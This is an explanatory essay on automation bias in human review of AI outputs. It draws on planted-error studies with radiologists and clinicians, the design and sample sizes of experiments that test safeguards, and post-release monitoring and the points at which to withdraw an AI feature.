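*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested this with planted errors. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked alone in the first session. In the others they saw results that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the 90 wrong. The researchers told the radiologists that the system would either keep or delete the AI's result. In the last session they said it would keep the result, and a box outlined any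 area the AI had supposedly called suspicious.

| | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (4 X-rays) | Needless scans when the AI said "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results caused far more errors than keeping the results on record did. Keeping the result rather than deleting it raised needless scans by 5.5 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Missed cancers also increased, but that could have been due to chance. Only five radiologists remained in the analysis, so the eight X-rays gave 40 decisions, and 5.5 points is about two of them. The radiologists also knew that no patient could sue them. The effect could be much larger in a real hospital, where a lawyer might later ask why a doctor had ignored the AI.

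The box seems to have reduced missed cancers, although it never appeared on the X-rays that the AI had wrongly called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it saved the radiologists effort on other images, which left them more attention for these. But the session with the box always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times.

If keeping a record does discourage radiologists from disagreeing with the AI, the effect probably depends on what is recorded. Recording that a radiologist overruled the AI could make overruling feel risky. Recording that the radiologist looked at the previous scan before deciding would give credit for checking, whether or not the radiologist agreed with the AI.

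### NYU Langone's countermeasures

*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that NYU Langone added links to the source notes after its study of AI-drafted hospital summaries. It also made education and real-time decision support priorities as more clinicians got the tool.

The links should make a single fact much quicker to check, but they help less when a summary puts events in the wrong order, a common error in the drafts that Small and colleagues tested. For example, a summary might say that a patient bled after starting a blood thinner, when the bleeding came first. Each fact may still link to a genuine note, so the physician would have to open both notes and compare the dates to catch the error.

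Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2025 that NYU planned a randomized trial that would give the tool to some clinicians and not others, and measure the quality of their notes and the time they spent on them. If everyone with the tool also has the links, the trial can show whether the tool and links together help, but not whether the links themselves do. Testing the links would require a third group that has the tool without them.

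Most hospitals also count the physician's own review as a safeguard, and physicians seem to agree. In *When AI Writes Back*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians using Epic's draft replies at an academic health center. Most had no ethical concerns as long as they reviewed each message before sending it. Several were also reassured about privacy because the AI was inside the record system. But one worried that overworked medical assistants "may just point and click." In the planted-error experiment, physicians reviewed every message and still missed two-thirds of the errors.

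Making the AI look less like the rest of the host software might also help. There was a hint of this in the smart-home experiment with separate voices, but a new color may not be enough. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants' trust spread from one drone to another even though the four drones differed in color, wing shape and size.

### An experiment that crosses placement with the safeguard

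None of this evidence compares the same safeguard inside and outside the host software. To do that, the tax company could extend the home-office test to four groups, who would use either the tax program or a chatbot window, each with or without the link. As before, every group would get the same right and wrong answers. The invented results below show what the researchers would look for.

| Share who enter the $1,000 | Without the link | With the link | Reduction |
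|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot window | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Tax program | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

In this example, the link works in both places, but half as well in the tax program. Statisticians call the 10-point difference between the two reductions an interaction. The company should decide in advance whether to compare the reductions in percentage points or as proportions, because the two methods can give different results. If the link had cut the tax program's figure from 60% to 40%, it would have prevented the same number of errors per 100 people in both places, but a smaller proportion of the errors in the tax program.

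Detecting an interaction takes four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size. To estimate a main effect, such as the link's average effect across both placements, researchers compare one half of the participants with the other half. To estimate an interaction, they have to combine the averages of four groups, each containing a quarter of the participants. Smaller groups give less precise averages, and four averages contribute more random error than two, so the standard error is twice as large. Halving it to match the main effect's standard error takes four times as many participants.

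If the interaction is only half the size of the main effect, the standard error must be halved again, which takes another four times as many people, or sixteen times in all. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains this calculation and treats an interaction of half the size as a reasonable assumption. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only about a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction.

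*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* distinguishes between effects that reverse, disappear or shrink. The next table applies these distinctions to the link, assuming that the link always cuts the chatbot's figure from 40% to 20% and that each person sees one wrong answer. The sample sizes are based on the usual statistical standards.

| What happens to the link in the tax program | Share who enter the $1,000 there, without → with the link | Interaction | People needed in total |
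|---|---|---|---|
| It backfires | 60% → 70% | 30 points | About 300 |
| It stops working | 60% → 60% | 20 points | About 690 |
| It works half as well | 60% → 50% | 10 points | About 2,800 |

Testing the link in the chatbot window alone would take about 160 people. The last two rows need roughly four and seventeen times as many, which is close to the rule but not exact because percentages near 50% vary more from sample to sample. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a worked example with the same growth, in which halving the interaction raises the total from 664 to 2,656, and halving it again raises the total to 10,624.

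Researchers without that many participants may instead test the safeguard separately in each place, but finding a significant effect in one and not in the other doesn't show that placement matters, as the research-methods blog Data Colada warns. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and the link cuts the figure from 40% to 20% in the chatbot window and from 60% to 48% in the tax program. Only the first reduction is statistically significant. But the reductions differ by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so the link could easily work just as well in the tax program.

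A better way to reduce the number of participants is to show each person several wrong answers. If one person's responses to four of them are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.3), the four provide about as much information as two independent responses, and the study needs about 1,300 people instead of 2,800. Another is to have each person use both products a few weeks apart, as the radiologists did with their four sessions, although someone who discovers an error in the first session may be more careful in the second.

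A realistic test also has to include the conditions that might weaken the safeguard. The tax program should show its usual reminders, and participants should work at their usual speed. The test should last for weeks, because participants who notice a warning at first may stop noticing it by the end of the month. The researchers should keep the link's wording and destination the same in both products. If the tax program can show the source beside the answer and the chatbot can't, they have to decide whether that difference is part of the placement they want to test or a separate improvement.

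The crossed experiment shows whether placement changes a safeguard's effect, which matters to vendors and to anyone who wants to apply results from chatbot studies. Many employers don't need it. A hospital that has already bought an embedded AI, for example, mainly needs to know whether the safeguard works in that software. It can randomly give the safeguard to half of its clinicians and compare the two halves. As in the simpler home-office test, about 100 people in each half would be enough to detect a 20-point drop.

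### Monitoring after release

A test before release can't show how people will behave a year later, and vendors also update their models after release. Agweyu and colleagues argue in their safety review that health systems should monitor AI continuously, much as regulators watch for side effects of new drugs.

The most informative method is to keep planting errors in draft replies. A hospital can do this safely by sending clinicians messages from invented patients, with faulty drafts attached, and routing any replies to the testing team. These tests take some clinical time, and clinicians may learn to recognize them. If the hospital uses real messages instead, the software has to block the reply, point out the error and supply a correct draft. The hospital should exclude urgent messages, because a delay could cause harm and the clinician might phone the patient with the wrong advice before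 the software could intervene.

A law firm could plant errors in internal research memos and have a partner who isn't working on the case keep a list of them. Nothing should leave the firm until that partner has confirmed that every planted error is gone. An accounting firm could set its software to block the filing of any return that still contains a planted error.

Even a large employer will get only rough figures this way. If clinicians miss 40% of 200 planted errors in a quarter, the true miss rate is probably between 33% and 47%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% by the next quarter takes nearly 400 planted errors per quarter, or about two per clinician at a hospital with 200 clinicians.

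In the months between tests with planted errors, the hospital should use its usage logs to track how often clinicians edit the drafts they use and how often they open a source. Neither figure means much until it is compared with the results of those tests.

| Source opening | Planted errors missed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | Users check less, but choose what to check well |
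| Falls | Rise | Users have become complacent |
| No change | Rise | Users open sources without reading them, or the errors have become harder to see |

The hospital should look at how much checking varies among staff as well as the average, because a few people who never check can cause most of the harm. Penda found its disengaged clinicians this way. The hospital should also tell staff what it records and use the results for coaching, since people who fear punishment may open every source without reading any.

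After a model update, the old figures may no longer apply. Agweyu and colleagues say their trial's results are tied to the version of GPT-4o it used. A hospital could first run the new model in shadow mode, as Penda did with its comparison group, and have experts check a sample of the outputs before any clinician sees them. It should then plant the kinds of errors the new model makes. If the old model confused drug names and the new one misjudges urgency, a high score on drug-name errors is weak evidence of safety. The hospital can do this only if it knows about the update, so the contract should require the vendor to announce it in advance.

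### When to change the safeguard or withdraw the feature

The employer should set its limits before it sees any results, because when the results arrive it will already have paid for the product and some staff will have come to like it.

A safeguard that doesn't measurably reduce missed errors should be removed, even if it seems harmless, because it adds to the notices that users have learned to ignore. One that makes people reject correct outputs as often as wrong ones needs changing, unless errors are so serious that the extra work is worthwhile.

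For the AI feature itself, the natural limit is the number of serious errors that would happen without it. Suppose clinicians use 10,000 drafts a month, 1% of the drafts contain a serious error, and clinicians miss 40% of those errors, so 40 reach patients. If an audit of 10,000 replies written without AI finds 30 serious errors, the feature is making care less safe. The hospital could get back to 30 if clinicians missed only 30% of the errors, or if the vendor cut the share of drafts with a serious error to 0.75%.

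With the 200 planted errors from the earlier example, the share missed could be from 33% to 47%, which means 33 to 47 errors a month. If the other two figures are right, the hospital has enough evidence to act, because the whole range is above 30. It could first try a stronger safeguard, or restrict the feature to messages where errors do little harm, such as requests for appointments. If a retest still shows more serious errors than without AI, it should switch the drafts off for medical questions.

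A hospital should act on some errors without waiting for the quarterly figure. If an AI draft tells a patient with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis to rest at home, and the clinician sends it, the hospital should stop using AI to draft replies about new symptoms the same day and find out how many similar messages have already gone out.
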